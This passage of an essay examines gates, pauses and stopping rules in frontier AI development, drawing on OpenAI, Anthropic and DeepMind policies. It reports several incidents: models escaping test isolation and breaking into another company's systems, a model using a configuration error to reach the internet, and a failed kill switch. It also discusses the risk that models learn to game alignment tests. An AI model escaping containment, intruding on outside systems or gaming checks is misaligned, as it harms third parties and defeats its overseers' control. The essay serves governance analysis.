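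A review also needs a standard of evidence. Many proposals call for a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a report that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. Because each case applies to a particular use and setting, a case for running a model in isolation doesn't cover giving it to staff. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, partly because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

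Anthropic's gate was easier to state under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* explains that Version 3, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February and calls a voluntary framework, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them, but the reviews are advisory and Anthropic makes the decisions.

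Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review before internal deployment. The report rates a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as less likely to cause catastrophic harm when used by customers than when used inside the company. If that is right, the gate before staff use matters more for this danger than the gate before release.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm. Once a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model, and an internal governance body decides whether the case is good enough. The September 2025 version extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

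The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had already asked companies to set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a feature that company policies share. At all three companies, though, the people who decide whether a condition has been met work for the developer or sit on its board.

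### A pause before any release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company had reduced the models' safeguards to see the full extent of the risk. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into another company's systems. Keeping every safeguard on would have made the test safer but would have revealed less about what the models could do.

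OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. The company also put its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the safeguards.

On September 20 another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞 it took about two and a half hours to stop the work. A month earlier, OpenAI had set a rule that staff should pause an activity if it had likely breached a critical security boundary and they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch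 also failed.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers. It now has a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem. Work also pauses automatically, without waiting for a person, when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. But OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem, and if detection still took 15 minutes, a team of that size could do 2,500 hours of work before the pause.

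A gate placed just before release would have prevented neither incident. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) had argued that developers should do risk work before the final training run, mainly because it is less of a burden then. The incidents add a stronger reason, since they show that the run itself can hurt outsiders. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases of models reaching real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents escaped testing environments in at least 80 incidents. If developers have to pay for such harm, they have more reason to count it as part of the cost of a stage.

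### Limited access as a stage

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On June 9 it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

In the Roberts–Weitzman model, a stage only reveals what the finished project will be worth. The restricted stage could also make the next one safer, because attackers couldn't later use the flaws that the partners had fixed. OpenAI makes the same argument for giving defenders advanced AI before attackers have it, and now offers some of its strongest cybersecurity and life-science abilities only to vetted users.

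It is unclear how much the two months achieved. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, so the head start may have helped them less than the jump in hacking ability suggested.

Limited access also can't fully test a model's safeguards, because selected partners have little reason to attack them, while some members of the public will try for weeks. Fable 5's filters therefore faced their hardest test only after release. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it could still tighten the filters or withdraw the model.

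### What only use can teach

Companies say that some problems appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which staff had limited use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It then turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that the episode supported iterative deployment.

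Suppose a model fails badly once in a million sessions. Ten thousand test sessions have a 1 percent chance of showing the failure, and a million sessions of staff use have a 63 percent chance. If customers then start 100 million sessions a day, the failure will happen about 100 times on the first day. Discovering it after release does little harm if it wastes an hour of someone's time, but great harm if it lets a criminal into a hospital's network.

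OpenAI's example is also better evidence for staff use than for general release, because the company found the failures while few people had access. It is hard to know whether a repair has worked. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies report good results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. A model that passes tests built from last month's failures may have learned only to pass those tests. More use would help show whether the repair worked if the remaining failures are frequent and mild, but it could be disastrous if they are rare and severe.

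### Would a company really stop?

The pauses of 2026 are good evidence that developers will accept delay. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that had made OpenAI pause. Cotra notes that by late September Anthropic had also reported slowing some training.

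Delaying a project is different from abandoning it. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stressed that the August pause did not cover all research, training or products, and Axios observed that neither company was stopping. A pause to repair a fault can be very valuable, but these pauses don't show what a company would do if the repair failed, or if every further month of delay gave a rival the lead. The longer a company has worked on a model, the more escalation of commitment may also affect its judgment.

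Some of the rules explicitly take rivals into account. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Such clauses are understandable, since holding back alone may achieve little, but they make one company's gate depend on the least careful of the others. If five companies each independently held back 90 percent of the time, all five would hold back only 59 percent of the time.

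The companies acknowledge the pressure. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's view that its pause hurt its competitive position and that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. Similarly, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, paraphrases OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own if it has to, but can't manage the risk alone. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed for a public sale of shares, and future shareholders may add to the pressure by being less patient with delays.

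A stopping rule also needs evidence that could trigger it. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted that the risk was probably low but called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and the company's process would report low risk for 95 percent of safe models and 80 percent of dangerous ones. A report of low risk would then reduce the chance of danger only to 8.6 percent.

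Those reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR saw extensive private data for a November review of a different danger, the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. Anthropic's list of recent policy changes also includes an updated threshold for this danger. A threshold that is hard to measure and that the company can revise is a weak reason to expect the company to stop, although thresholds may need updating as people learn more.

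Both companies have promised outside evaluators more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups, including METR, that will work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had pledged. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, raises the more basic objection that METR has too few staff, is socially close to the people it reviews, and has only the authority that Anthropic can revoke.

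Giving embedded evaluators more access would make it harder for a company to overlook bad news, but it wouldn't make the company act on it. The evaluators have no power over the next training run, whereas the Department of Energy could block extra help for the Great Plains plant.
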